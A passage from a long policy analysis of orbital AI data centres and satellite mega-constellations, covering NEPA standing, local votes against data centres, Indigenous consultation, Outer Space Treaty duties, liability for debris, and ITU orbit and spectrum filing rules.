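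A resident of Inuvik would have a strong claim of injury, the loss of her dark winter sky. But because the 2023 definition of "extraterritorial" depends on effects inside the United States, she would have to show that Starmind also affected Americans before NEPA could apply, however badly it affected Inuvik.

| What she could try | Is it open to her? | Main obstacle | The most she could win |
|---|---|---|---|
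| Comment to the FCC | Yes, while it is considering an application | It has already ruled that the sky is outside its jurisdiction | A condition in the licence |
| Ask the commissioners to review Starmind | Until late December | She must explain why she took no part earlier | A new decision |
| Appeal to a US court | Probably, after the commissioners rule | The NEPA exemption, and the cost | An order to study the effects |
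| Sue SpaceX in Canada | Uncertain | She has no clear legal right to a dark sky | Damages, or an order that is hard to enforce in orbit |

The resident's cheapest way into an American court is to join an American group. An organisation can sue on behalf of its members if at least one of them could have sued alone, so an American member can provide standing while members abroad provide evidence. People abroad already take part in FCC proceedings, before cases reach court. A court brief by the International Dark-Sky Association (2023) lists the Astronomical Society of Edinburgh among those who addressed the FCC about second-generation Starlink, but the society did not join the appeal. The resident could also press the Canadian government to make a claim against the United States under the space treaties, but the government would decide whether to do so.

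### Votes on data centres on the ground

On 3 November 2026, American voters voted against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, all of which would restrict construction in some way, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents were worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people.

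Unlike a comment to the FCC, a binding local vote can stop a project. Voters also do not need legal standing, so they do not have to prove an injury or find a law that protects their interest. They can refuse a data centre simply because they do not want to live beside one.

However, a state can usually overrule them by passing a law that cancels a local ban, because American cities and counties get their powers from their states. Texas did this after voters in Denton banned fracking in November 2014. Within seven months the state had taken away cities' power to ban it, and Denton repealed its measure. Some state constitutions protect local self-government more strongly, and some state courts do not let voters decide zoning questions directly. Whether the November results last therefore depends on each state's law, and an industry may find it easier to lobby a few state legislatures than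 to win votes in many towns.

Local votes also leave out many of the people affected. Everyone who buys power from the same utility may pay more because of a data centre, but only residents of the town or county can vote on it. People downwind of its generators may live across the county line. If one town votes a project down and the company moves to the next, the people there had no say in that vote. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to bring a large data centre site into the city. The developer went ahead on the same land under the county's rules. The refusal led to a cooling system that would use much less water, but the city lost its power over later decisions about the project.

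### When Indigenous peoples have not agreed

Indigenous peoples can have a claim that does not depend on winning a local vote. In December 2024 the Canadian investor Kevin O'Leary announced Wonder Valley, a group of AI data centres in northern Alberta that could eventually use 7.5 gigawatts. The site is in the traditional territory of the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation. The following month the Nation's chief, Sheldon Sunshine, wrote an open letter to Alberta's premier, objecting that nobody had properly consulted the Nation and raising concerns about the water the project would take. The developers replied that they intended to consult.

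Canada's constitution requires governments to consult Indigenous peoples before making decisions that might affect their rights, and sometimes to change a plan as a result. The Supreme Court of Canada held in 2004 that this duty does not give Indigenous peoples a veto. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples goes further by calling on states to consult them to obtain their "free and informed consent" before approving a project that affects their lands. Governments disagree on whether they may proceed without that consent, and in practice the standard gives Indigenous peoples more than a right to be heard but less than a veto.

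These rights mostly depend on land, which makes them hard to apply to satellites. The July petition lists Indigenous cultural practices among the things a brighter sky would harm, but a constellation takes no one's territory. Canada's duty binds Canadian governments, not the FCC. A separate US law on historic preservation gives American tribes a right to be consulted on federal decisions that count as "undertakings". In the same draft as the NEPA exemption, the FCC asked for comments on whether licensing radio spectrum counts as one. If it decides not, tribes could lose the right to be consulted on those licenses too.

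### Do local refusals push data centres into orbit?

Supporters of orbital computing present it as a way to avoid resistance on the ground. In its application, Blue Origin promises computing that works "independently of Earth-based constraints". If supporters are right, towns that refuse data centres are helping to put more satellites in a sky that everyone shares.

The evidence so far is weak. SpaceX applied for Starmind nine months before the November votes, although local opposition was already growing. The United States also has about 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, so even if each of the 41 measures had closed a different one to data centres, only about a tenth of one percent would be closed. A company that one town turns away can usually find another, or return with a better design, as happened in Tucson.

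Orbital data centres are also too expensive, and their capacity too small, to replace many sites on the ground soon. Even by the lowest estimate Canales compared, local refusals would have to raise costs on the ground by half before moving to orbit saved money. With the launches cleared so far, SpaceX could keep roughly 24,000 satellites in orbit. They would use about 2.4 gigawatts, less than a third of what O'Leary plans for Wonder Valley alone. Refusals could still push data centres into orbit later, if many states banned them while launches became much cheaper.

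### Can a few people block what benefits many?

The objection to local votes is that they let a small number of people decide on something that many others would use. Suppose a data centre would cost each of a town's 5,000 residents $2,000 in noise, water and higher bills, or $10 million in total. Ten million customers elsewhere would gain $3 each, or $30 million. If the town votes no, the world is $20 million worse off. The same thing happens with housing and power lines, where the neighbours come to the meeting and most of the people who would benefit do not know about it.

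But the company can offer the town money. If it paid each resident $3,000, the residents would come out $1,000 ahead, and the customers' gains would still exceed the payments by $15 million. The company makes an offer only because the town can refuse the project. This works less well when the money goes into the town's budget but the noise affects only a few streets, or when residents would lose something they do not want to sell.

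Bargaining power also depends on whether the company can build elsewhere. Suppose it asks 193 towns to take a data centre, and each has only a 1% chance of agreeing. If the towns decide independently, the company has an 86% chance of finding at least one that will. A satellite constellation would need every country under it to agree. If all 193 members of the United Nations had a veto, and each independently had a 99% chance of agreeing, there would be only a 14% chance that they all agreed. The last few governments to agree could also demand almost any price.

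## What do the space treaties require of the state that gives permission?

No country beneath Starmind's orbits can veto it. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a private operator needs permission from only one country, the authorising state, which for SpaceX is the United States. The authorising state owes duties to every other country that is party to the treaty.

These duties are binding, but the treaty created no court to enforce them. Another country could generally sue the United States at the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, only with American consent, because the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's authority in the 1980s. Otherwise it can protest, negotiate or take countermeasures. *Mega-constellations and International Law* (Byers and Boley, 2023) describes countermeasures as acts, such as economic sanctions, that would normally be illegal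 but become lawful in response to a breach. Few governments would impose sanctions on the United States to protect the night sky.

### Permission and supervision

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for its "national activities" in space, including those of private companies (United Nations, 2002). The state must authorise these companies and supervise them continuously. Lawyers broadly agree on these duties but disagree about how closely a state must supervise a company and which effects that supervision must cover.

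Under international law, a state cannot excuse a treaty breach by pointing to how it divides power among its agencies. So even if the FCC ruled correctly that satellite brightness is outside its jurisdiction under American law, Congress must give someone the job of limiting brightness if the treaty requires the United States to do so. Article VI does not settle whether the treaty requires this, because it only obliges a state to make its companies follow the rest of the treaty.

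Governments can hold each other to Article VI through diplomacy, as China tried in 2021 when it complained about Starlink satellites near its space station. A private person would struggle to use the article in an American court, since judges there seldom apply a treaty unless Congress has passed a law to carry it out.

### For the benefit of all countries

Under Article I, states must use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", and every state is free to use it without discrimination. SpaceX's satellites depend on that freedom, which nobody seriously disputes.

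The meaning of "benefit" is much less settled. Some developing countries want it to include a share of what others gain from space. Spacefaring countries have generally treated it as an aim, and a 1996 UN declaration left each state free to decide how it cooperates. On the loosest reading, the United States complies by letting its companies sell services abroad.

In June 2026 a group of African states, with Brazil, Mexico and others, was seeking agreement on a framework for sharing benefits. Egypt described the framework in the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 69th session, 851th meeting* (2026), and called for training, technology transfer and, where appropriate, money. The push for a new framework suggests that Article I does not already give these countries a share they can enforce. The article calls space the "province of all mankind", a weaker status than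 the common heritage of mankind, which later treaties applied to the Moon and the deep seabed.

### Can one operator fill an orbit?

Article II prohibits national appropriation of space "by claim of sovereignty, by means of use or occupation ...". The United States claims no sovereignty over Starmind's orbits. The dispute is about whether a company appropriates an orbital band by putting so many satellites there that nobody else can safely use it.

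Byers and Boley (2023), in *Mega-constellations*, argue that this could easily count as appropriation by "other means". They compare regulators' first-come, first-served approach to the California gold rush, when miners kept others off a site by being there first. (Byers is an international lawyer, and Boley is the astronomer who co-wrote the study of Starmind's rings.)

Suppose an American company put 16,000 satellites of Starlink's size at an altitude of 700 km, bringing the number in that orbit just below Lewis's limit for runaway debris. Brazil could not later add 5,000 without helping to push the orbit past the limit, even though the United States had never claimed to own anything. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Data centres in space are a bad idea* calls this exclusivity without formal sovereignty and points out that Article II does not clearly cover it.

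Defenders of large constellations reply that operators are using a freedom that Article I gives to everyone, and that their licences expire and their satellites come down. They add that countries have kept satellites in the same geostationary slots for decades, excluding others, and that nobody treats that as appropriation. Byers and Boley answer that the ITU coordinates those slots but does not play the same role in low Earth orbit.

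Dominating an orbit is also different from closing it to others. By early 2023 Starlink made up 52% of the mass in low Earth orbit, according to the University of Cambridge's *Holding up the skies*, yet competitors have since launched large constellations. If crowding an orbit counted as appropriation, every satellite would appropriate a little of it.

Another defence, that Article II covers only "national" appropriation and SpaceX is not a nation, is weak because Article VI makes the United States responsible for the company's activities. It would be odd if a state could license a company to do something the state may not do itself.

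The defenders seem to have the better case for Starlink today. Their case would be weaker for Starmind at full size if other countries could show that they had no safe way to enter the same orbits. SpaceX could keep replacing its satellites and renewing its licence, so the occupation could be permanent in practice. No international court has ruled on the question. JURIST's *SpaceX, OneWeb and the ‘Mega’ Effect of Mega-Constellations on International Space Law* (2021) points out that states' later practice can influence how lawyers interpret a treaty. If governments do not object as orbits fill up, their silence may strengthen the view that such occupation is legal.

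### Who pays when something breaks

Article VII makes a state liable if an object it launches damages another country or its people, and the Liability Convention of 1972 sets out the details. A "launching state" is one that launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. One satellite can therefore have several launching states, and a victim's government can demand full compensation from any of them.

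The launching state must pay for damage a satellite causes on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, even if nobody was careless. It must pay for damage to another satellite in space only if the state, or someone it is responsible for, was at fault.

Fault in space is hard to prove because no binding international rules define what counts as careful operation. Byers and Boley suggest that judges could look at voluntary guidelines, normal industry practice, or whether a company's satellites fail unusually often. The victim must also show where the debris came from. In 2013 a fragment from a 2007 Chinese weapon test disabled a Russian satellite, but many dangerous fragments are too small to track. Even when the source is obvious, governments may prefer not to make a claim. Neither the United States nor Russia made one after their satellites collided in 2009.

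Only governments can claim under the convention. A person whose house is hit has to rely on her government to claim for her, and the convention does not oblige that government to claim or to pass on the money. The convention does not cover damage to the launching state's own citizens. In March 2024 a piece of discarded equipment from the International Space Station fell through the roof of a house in Florida, and the owners sought compensation from NASA under American law.

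### Cosmos 954

Canada made the only known claim under the convention. On 24 January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet surveillance satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada. It scattered radioactive debris over 124,000 square kilometres, according to the Government of Canada's *Previous nuclear incidents and accidents*. Canadian and American teams searched until October and recovered about 0.1% of the satellite's power source.

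Canada spent nearly C$14 million on the search and clean-up. It claimed C$6,041,174.70 from the Soviet Union, which paid C$3 million in April 1981, as documents in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981) show. The payment was about half the claim, or a fifth of what Canada had spent. *After the Fall*, a legal analysis of the case, explains that Canada's claim left out interest and the cost of staff and equipment it would have paid for anyway. The Soviet Union did not expressly admit legal liability in the settlement.

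Canada claimed no injuries or wrecked buildings, but argued that radioactive debris had made part of its territory unfit for use and that this was damage to property. The settlement left that argument untested. If it is right, a country could claim compensation for land or water polluted by satellite debris, but debris would still have to land there.

### A ruined house and a brighter sky

Suppose a piece of a Starmind satellite destroys an empty house in Inuvik, Canada, and rebuilding it would cost C$500,000. The United States is the launching state, so Canada does not have to prove that SpaceX was careless. Canada has a year to present its claim through diplomats. If the governments cannot settle within another year, either can demand a three-person commission, with one member chosen by each side and a chair chosen jointly. Choosing the chair can take six months, and the commission normally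 has a year to decide.

Canada could therefore wait about three and a half years for an answer. The commission's decision is binding only if both governments have agreed to be bound. Otherwise it is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith. The United States would probably pay, because the sum is small and it would want other countries to pay when their debris fell on Americans. The owner could instead sue in an American court, but Canada could not claim for the same damage while her case was under way.

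Public scrutiny can also prevent such accidents. According to early Starlink filings, each satellite had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a casualty when it came down. Byers and Boley calculate that replacing 12,000 of them would have carried a 45% chance of at least one casualty. The issue came up in the FCC's public consultation, and SpaceX changed some components so that the satellites would burn up completely.

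Now suppose nothing hits the house, but Starmind brightens the sky over Inuvik all winter. The convention defines damage as death, injury or other harm to health, or lost or damaged property. Nobody owns a dark sky, so losing it does not count as damage. The definition also leaves out the cultural losses described in Bond University's *A new night sky*, such as harm to Indigenous teaching and ceremony.

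| | Ruined house | Brighter sky |
|---|---|---|
| Does it count as damage? | Yes, to property | No |
| Who caused it? | One satellite, if investigators can identify the fragment | Perhaps several constellations from several countries |
| How would Canada measure the loss? | The cost of rebuilding | No agreed method |
| What could it claim under the convention? | C$500,000 | Nothing |

Very bright satellites could be an exception. Randolph reports that looking at Reflect Orbital's test mirror through a telescope could permanently damage eyes and sensors. A government could at least try to claim for a blinded observer or a burnt-out camera, since these are personal injury and property damage. Claiming for images that satellites spoiled without harming the telescope would be much harder.

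### Due regard and consultation

Article IX is more promising for protecting the night sky. It requires states to act in space with "due regard to the corresponding interests" of other states. If a state has reason to believe that a planned activity could harmfully interfere with others' peaceful exploration and use of space, it must consult them first. A state that fears such interference can also request consultation.

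Byers and Boley argue that astronomers are exploring or using space even though they work on the ground, partly because of how Article IX came about. Between 1961 and 1963 the US military released millions of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, in an experiment called West Ford. The International Astronomical Union protested that nobody had the right to change the Earth's environment significantly "without full international study and agreement". Such complaints led the UN's space committee to take up harmful interference. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union drafted a principle on it that later became the basis for Article IX.

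That history strongly supports reading Article IX as protecting astronomy. Byers and Boley go further, arguing that due regard, read together with modern environmental law, requires a state to assess the environmental effects of a large constellation before licensing it. They argue that the United States broke international law by licensing Starlink without an assessment, and that construction should pause until the United States does one. The same reasoning would apply to Starmind.

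This claim is harder to accept. In ordinary language, having due regard for someone's interests means considering them properly, which doesn't require avoiding all harm to them. Governments have licensed constellations for years without such assessments, and other governments have rarely called this illegal. Byers and Boley also accept that satellites are a lawful use of space and that there is no consensus on how to balance them against astronomy. Still, it is difficult to see how the United States can give the sky due regard if the agency that licenses satellites says it has no power to consider it.

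Article IX offers less protection to the atmosphere. It requires states to avoid harmful changes to the Earth's environment only when those changes are caused by bringing in "extraterrestrial matter". That term covers Moon dust or microbes from another planet, but it is doubtful whether it covers aluminium mined on Earth and launched in a satellite.

Chile could request consultation on behalf of the observatories it hosts, and Canada could do the same for its astronomers. Canada would have a weaker case if it relied only on people in Inuvik who like to look at the stars, because Article IX protects states' exploration and use of space. Even a successful request would lead only to talks, and SpaceX might not have to change anything.

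### The duty to prevent cross-border harm

Article III requires states to follow general international law in space, which includes a duty to prevent serious environmental harm to other countries. In 1941 a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter that had damaged crops and trees in Washington State. UN declarations in 1972 and 1992 extended this duty to areas outside any country's territory, and the ICJ treats it as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. The duty requires reasonable care, including assessing serious risks beforehand, but not a guarantee that no harm will occur.

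Astronomers want governments to apply this duty to satellites. Their *Call to Protect the Dark and Quiet Sky from Harmful Interference* (2024) also cites a 1979 convention on air pollution that defines pollution to include energy, and so perhaps light. But that convention covers pollution that starts in an area under a country's jurisdiction, which hardly describes sunlight reflecting off a satellite in orbit.

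On 23 July 2025 the ICJ gave an advisory opinion on climate change that may help more. McGill University's *With Due Diligence* connects it to space law. The court found that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that this includes regulating private companies. It added that a state could break international law by, for example, granting licences to explore for fossil fuels. By the same reasoning, a state might breach this duty by licensing satellites.

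The opinion fits some of Starmind's effects better than others. It applies most directly to greenhouse gases from rocket launches, though these may be small beside a country's other emissions. It could plausibly extend to metals from burnt-up satellites, because incomplete science does not excuse a state from taking precautions. It is hardest to apply to the night sky, because someone would have to show that the extra light was significant environmental harm. That would be easier to show for Reflect Orbital's 50,000 planned mirrors than for data centres too faint to see.

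The Outer Space Institute, which Byers and Boley lead, wants the UN General Assembly to ask the ICJ for a separate opinion on light and radio pollution from satellites. A majority of countries could make the request, so the United States could not block it alone. The opinion would not bind anyone, but *Millions of satellites orbiting Earth?* (Pultarova, 2026) reported in September that lawyers could use it in national courts. The climate opinion took 28 months from request to answer. At that pace, the court could give its opinion on satellites well before SpaceX's first deployment deadline in 2033.

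### What governments have done

By early December 2026, no government appears to have formally protested against Starmind or requested consultation under Article IX over any AI constellation. The European Southern Observatory objected, but its member states did not object themselves.

Governments had ten months to object while the FCC considered the application. Some may not want a dispute with the United States, and others hope to launch large constellations of their own. In its June statement, Egypt cited due regard, the ban on appropriation and states' responsibility for private companies, but it did not name any constellation. It also insisted that new rules should not restrict developing countries' use of space.

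Egypt was speaking at the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), where states negotiate space law. The committee adopted guidelines on debris in 2007 and 21 guidelines on the sustainable use of space in 2019, all of them voluntary. It decides by consensus, which has become harder as its membership has grown from 67 states in 2007 to 110.

In 2022 several states and astronomical organisations proposed that COPUOS set up an expert group to monitor interference from satellites and recommend remedies. The proposal failed in June 2023 for lack of consensus. Chile and Spain then led the creation of a group of supportive countries, which now has 22 members, according to Green's *Focus Group of the Group of Friends*. The group helped put dark skies and large satellite constellations on a COPUOS subcommittee's agenda for five years from February 2025. IAU CPS's *UN meeting features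 satellite impact on astronomy* reports that, after the first discussion, Piero Benvenuti of the International Astronomical Union said diplomats had never spent so much time on the subject.

The committee has since had trouble agreeing even on routine matters. According to *COPUOS at a turning point* (Martinez, 2026), the committee failed to adopt a report of its own meeting in June 2026, which left it without an agreed agenda for 2027. A UN funding shortage had cut the session by a day, and some documents arrived on the last afternoon. Delegates also argued over the term "developing countries", which the United States wanted to replace with "countries in special situations".

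Martinez reports that members remain determined to keep the consensus rule. The rule gives the Maldives, which joined in 2026, the same power as the United States to block a text. But it also lets the United States block any limit on American constellations, even if the other 109 members want one.

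## How are orbit and spectrum shared out, and whom does the ITU represent?

COPUOS can rarely agree on more than voluntary guidelines, but the ITU makes binding rules. Its member states revise the Radio Regulations, the treaty on the use of radio, at a World Radiocommunication Conference about every four years, and the changes need no new round of ratifications. *One million (paper) satellites*, a 2023 article in *Science* by Falle, Wright and colleagues, argues that this makes the ITU uniquely able to manage low Earth orbit. But states set up the ITU to prevent radio interference, and it has much less control over the satellites themselves.

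### From filing to register

Only a state can file with the ITU, so a company has to ask a government to file on its behalf. The process then has five main steps.

1. The state sends the ITU a filing with the system's frequencies, orbits and number of satellites. It may start with a short notice and add a detailed request for coordination later.
2. The ITU publishes the request. Other states usually have four months to respond if they think the system could interfere with theirs.
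3. The filing state negotiates with those states, and the operator may have to lower its power, change frequencies or point its antennas elsewhere. A later filer has to seek agreement from earlier ones, which gives earlier filings priority.
4. The state notifies the ITU of the frequencies it will use. The ITU checks them against the Radio Regulations and enters them in its Master International Frequency Register, and later systems must then avoid harmful interference with them.
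5. The operator has to start using the frequencies within seven years of the filing, or the filing lapses.

Suppose Kenya files in 2028 for 300 satellites in a band that an earlier Chinese filing also covers. Kenya has to seek China's agreement and may have to design its system around satellites that do not exist. Waiting for the Chinese filing to lapse could delay the project by years.

Viasat's *Market Access for Satellite Services in the New Space Age* (2026) points out that the ITU registers constellations but does not license them. A constellation can enter the register before its state has finished negotiating with other states, and even if the ITU has found that it might cause harmful interference. The company wants governments to be stricter with Starlink, its competitor, but Viasat's basic point is not controversial. Falle and colleagues also note that the ITU has no real enforcement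 powers and relies on national regulators.

The register also does not reserve physical space in low orbit. Two states can file for satellites at the same altitude, and if their signals do not interfere, the ITU has no reason to object, even if the satellites might collide. The operators and the states that authorise them are responsible for avoiding collisions.

### The deadlines

A constellation can meet the seven-year deadline with a single satellite that works in one of its planned orbits for 90 days. Until 2019 that was enough to secure the whole filing, however many satellites it listed. The conference that year added later deadlines for most of the bands that large constellations use. In those bands, an operator must have 10% of its satellites in orbit two years after the seven-year period ends, 50% after five years and all of them after seven.

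The FCC gave Starmind the same intervals. The table compares them with the deadlines for CTC-1 and CTC-2, two constellations that China filed for in late December 2025. The Chinese figures combine the two constellations, on the assumption that the 2019 rules apply to them.

| Requirement | Time after filing | Starmind | CTC-1 and CTC-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | 7 years | November 2033: 1 satellite | December 2032: 1 for each |
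| 10% | 9 years | November 2035: 100,000 | December 2034: about 19,300 |
| 50% | 12 years | November 2038: 500,000 | December 2037: 96,714 |
| 100% | 14 years | November 2040: 1,000,000 | December 2039: 193,428 |

The FCC counts Starmind's deadlines from the day it granted the licence (most of the dates appear in Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*). The ITU counts from the day it receives a state's filing, which is often earlier. If the United States filed for Starmind when SpaceX applied to the FCC in January 2026, the first ITU deadline would fall about ten months before the FCC's.

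An operator that misses a later deadline keeps its place on the register, but for fewer satellites. The ITU sets the new maximum at ten times the number in orbit at the 10% deadline, twice the number at the 50% deadline and the actual number at the final deadline. Suppose SpaceX had 24,000 Starmind satellites in orbit on each date, roughly the number that the launches cleared so far could sustain. Its maximum would fall from one million to 240,000, then 48,000 and finally 24,000.

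An operator therefore risks little by exaggerating its filing. It loses only its claim to the satellites it failed to launch, and if it gets one into orbit, it keeps the full claim for the first nine years.

### Places reserved for every country

Article 44 of the ITU's constitution calls for orbits and frequencies to be used efficiently and equitably, taking account of "the special needs of the developing countries". These aims can conflict. Giving frequencies to whoever can use them now is efficient, but the best ones may be taken by the time a poorer country can afford satellites. It is fairer to reserve a share for that country, though the share may sit idle for decades.

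States chose to reserve shares of part of the geostationary orbit. This orbit is a single ring about 36,000 km above the equator, and satellites that use the same frequencies over the same area have to stay a few degrees apart. At 2° apart, the ring has room for 180 of them, fewer than the ITU's 194 member states. Satellites can be closer together if they use different frequencies or serve regions far from each other, but developing countries still had good reason to fear that nothing useful would be left for them.

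ITU conferences in 1977 and 1983 drew up plans that gave countries orbital positions and channels for broadcasting television by satellite. A 1988 plan for other satellite communications gave every member at least one position from which to serve its own territory, with 800 MHz of spectrum in each direction. A country keeps this share even if it waits to use it, but an actual satellite gets full recognition only after the country has notified the ITU and begun using the share.

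The plans cover only some frequency bands. In the others, priority goes to whoever files first, even for geostationary satellites, and this made orbital positions worth collecting. Falle and colleagues describe how Tongasat, a company acting for the government of Tonga, filed for positions in the 1980s and 1990s and leased them to foreign satellite companies. Tonga was a small country claiming part of a resource that larger countries dominated, but it had no satellites of its own to put in those positions.

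A reserved share is also hard to use without money. A communications satellite can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a country with a small population may never earn that back from one that covers only its own territory. Over the years, systems outside the plans also exposed some countries' reserved television channels to more interference. By 2019 some of these channels, many of them African, were so exposed that the ITU let the countries apply for replacements.

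### Why the Bogotá Declaration failed

Some equatorial countries had wanted much more than a reserved share. In December 1976, Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya and others claimed sovereignty over the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territory. Their Bogotá Declaration would have required anyone placing a satellite there to get the consent of the country below.

They argued that the orbit exists because of the Earth's gravity and is therefore a natural resource of the countries beneath it. The Outer Space Treaty bans national claims in outer space but does not define where outer space begins, so they said the ban did not cover this orbit.

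The physical part of the argument is weak. The whole Earth's gravity holds a satellite in orbit, and Colombia contributes no more to this than a country of the same mass elsewhere. The same reasoning would put the Moon's orbit under national control. The treaty does not define where space begins, but serious proposals put the boundary at around 100 km, far below the geostationary orbit.

The declaration also had too few supporters. Countries with satellites rejected it and kept launching, and the equatorial countries could not stop them. Most developing countries are not on the equator and would have gained little from having to ask Colombia or Indonesia for permission instead of competing with the United States and the Soviet Union.

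The pressure had some effect. In 1982 ITU members added the words about developing countries' special needs to the union's basic treaty, and a reference to the "geographical situation of particular countries". The plan for communications satellites followed in 1988. Equatorial countries now make more modest requests. In a 2026 transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Scientific and Technical Subcommittee*, Indonesia supports preserving the geostationary orbit as a limited natural resource and does not claim to own any of it.

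### Paper satellites

Low orbit has no reserved shares, and states have filed for far more satellites than anyone is likely to launch. Falle and colleagues examined ITU filings from 2017 to 2022, counting constellations of ten or more satellites and trying to exclude repeats. They found more than 300 constellations totaling over a million satellites, more than 115 times the number then working in orbit. China had filed for about 65 of the constellations and the United States for about 45.

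About a third of the satellites were in one filing, which Rwanda made in September 2021 for Cinnamon-937, a constellation of 337,320 satellites. Media reports linked the constellation to E-Space, a French company founded by the American entrepreneur Greg Wyler. In June 2023 France filed for another E-Space constellation, with 116,640 satellites, which left it unclear how many the company really planned.

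Companies have several reasons to file for more than they need. A large filing can attract investors, or the company may hope to sell its spectrum rights or keep them until the technology improves. An operator can also divide one constellation among several filings. The United States submitted second-generation Starlink in about 22 filings. The ITU has found that some operators divide constellations because each part can pass a test of interference with geostationary satellites that the whole would fail.

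A company can also choose which government files for it. SpaceX has filed through the United States, Norway and Germany, and OneWeb through Britain, France and Mexico. The Solomon Islands filed for an Australian company, and Papua New Guinea for an American one. Falle and colleagues worry about "flags of convenience", as when ships register in countries with lax rules. But they do not accuse these countries of bad faith, because filing is one of the few ways a small country can enter the industry.

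The 2019 deadlines do not seem to have discouraged large filings, since states filed for over 900,000 of the million satellites after adopting them. Most of these satellites have not yet reached any deadline. A filing from 2020, for example, reaches its seven-year limit in 2027 and the 10% deadline in 2029. The rule may eventually clear many of these satellites from the register, but deadlines so far away do little to deter states from filing.

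China's filings in the last week of December 2025 covered about 203,000 satellites. Nearly all of them belonged to two constellations, CTC-1 and CTC-2, with 96,714 satellites each. Hill, in *Weekly Wrap*, reports that the institute behind them registered in China only on 30 December and had no website. According to ISS Tracker's *China files ITU paperwork for megaconstellations totaling nearly 200,000 satellites*, each would have 3,660 orbital planes, and CTC-1 had already reached the coordination-request stage.

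Grey (2026), in *The 200,000-Satellite Filing*, concludes from the scale alone that the filing is not a near-term plan. Chinese media do not really dispute that. According to China in Space's *Chinese News Outlets Say Giant Constellation Filing Is Lawful*, they say the filings follow the rules and are not a final deployment plan. In June 2026, Advanced Television's *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* gave a higher total, though it is unclear whether this included new satellites. The article put the number of Chinese satellites in orbit at between 1,300 and 1,900.

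Both sides have a point. China used the existing rules, and a month later SpaceX asked the FCC for five times as many satellites. But outsiders can learn very little from a filing that is such a poor guide to what its operator will build. An astronomer in Chile trying to predict what the sky might look like in 2035 could find well over a million satellites in the ITU's records and have no good way to tell which ones will be launched.

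### Brazil's case for latecomers

Brazil wants the ITU to abandon first-come, first-served rules in low orbit. Carlos Manuel Baigorri, head of Brazil's telecoms regulator, Anatel, made the case in Washington in December 2025. According to Alta Grove's *The president of Brazil's Anatel telecom regulator on changing ITU rules*, he argued that countries develop at different times, and that being able to use the orbits now does not entitle a country to "grab everything". He wants the ITU to protect later access to low orbit, as it does for the geostationary orbit, and to deal with debris and collisions.

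Brazil has some support. In June 2025 communications ministers from the BRICS group, which also includes Russia, India and China, declared that access to the geostationary orbit was generally well protected and that the rules for other orbits could be better. Six months later China made its largest filings ever. The filings make it harder to believe that the whole group would accept strict limits, although a country can want fairer rules and still secure its place under the existing ones.

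The main difficulty is deciding what to reserve. A geostationary satellite can serve one country continuously from one position, but a satellite in low orbit passes over a country in minutes. To serve Brazil all day from low orbit, an operator needs a constellation whose satellites spend most of their time over other places. Baigorri did not offer a technical solution. States could perhaps reserve frequencies or a share of a constellation's capacity, but neither would guarantee Brazil room to fly its own satellites safely.

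The United States opposes the broader role Brazil wants for the ITU, and so do China and Russia, according to ITU officials. American supporters of the satellite industry want the 2027 conference to make more spectrum available and loosen limits on power. ICLE's *Leading on LEO Satellite Policy* (2026), a think tank's advice to the US government, argues that this would let operators expand, cut costs and offer better services around the world. It calls the present limits outdated and needlessly strict.

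That case deserves weight because so many people are still offline. Spectrum kept unused for a country's future constellation connects nobody today. Investors may also hesitate to pay for thousands of satellites if later arrivals can take part of the spectrum. Filing first does not guarantee success either. OneWeb had priority over Starlink in an important band, but Starlink is now more than ten times as large because SpaceX could launch so many satellites on its own rockets.

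The OneWeb example also weakens the case for Brazil's proposal, since a reserved share would not give Brazil rockets. But it does not resolve Baigorri's main concern, because an orbit already near Lewis's limit for runaway debris growth may have no safe room left for Brazil, regardless of what is recorded in the frequency register.

### Doha and Shanghai

The ITU's highest body, the Plenipotentiary Conference, met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. The FCC licensed Starmind on 25 November. The next day, delegates adopted the conference's first resolution on exploring the Moon, which the ITU (2026) called a landmark. The resolution supports work on radio frequencies for lunar missions, for which ten countries have so far made filings.

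Delegates from 179 states also agreed on priorities for AI standards, resilient cables and satellites, affordable internet access and the effects of telecoms on the climate. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists the main outcomes, and none of them changes the rules for filings in low orbit. The Plenipotentiary Conference sets the union's general direction, while the radio conferences amend the Radio Regulations, so Brazil has less reason to take the omission as a snub.

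The next radio conference meets in Shanghai from 18 October to 11 November 2027. About 80% of its agenda concerns space, according to Alta Grove's *ITU WRC-27, its agenda heavily laden with space issues*. States will discuss fair access to the Q and V bands, a group of high frequencies that Hofer (2025) addresses in *WRC-27 Agenda Item 1.6*. This item is the closest to Brazil's concern, but it covers only part of the spectrum. Other items include frequencies for links between satellites and mobile phones, and up to 11,000 MHz for the ground stations that connect constellations to the internet.

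The most contentious item may be 1.5, on stopping satellite services in countries that have not authorised them. India is especially interested because it found Starlink operating there in 2021 without a licence. ICLE traces the proposal to Iran and Russia and calls it a potentially dangerous step towards authoritarian control.

States decide each conference's agenda at the one before. In 2023, more than two years before SpaceX applied for Starmind, they set the agenda for the Shanghai conference. That agenda may already be too long. Revathi Manneppalli of India's communications ministry notes that the preparatory report grew from 800 pages in 2015 to about 1,100 in 2023, while the conference still lasts four weeks. She suggests meeting on space issues every two years. In *One million paper satellites*, Wright and Falle expect that changes to the filing rules may have to wait until 2031.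 By then SpaceX could have been launching data centres for several years.

### Who speaks at the ITU?

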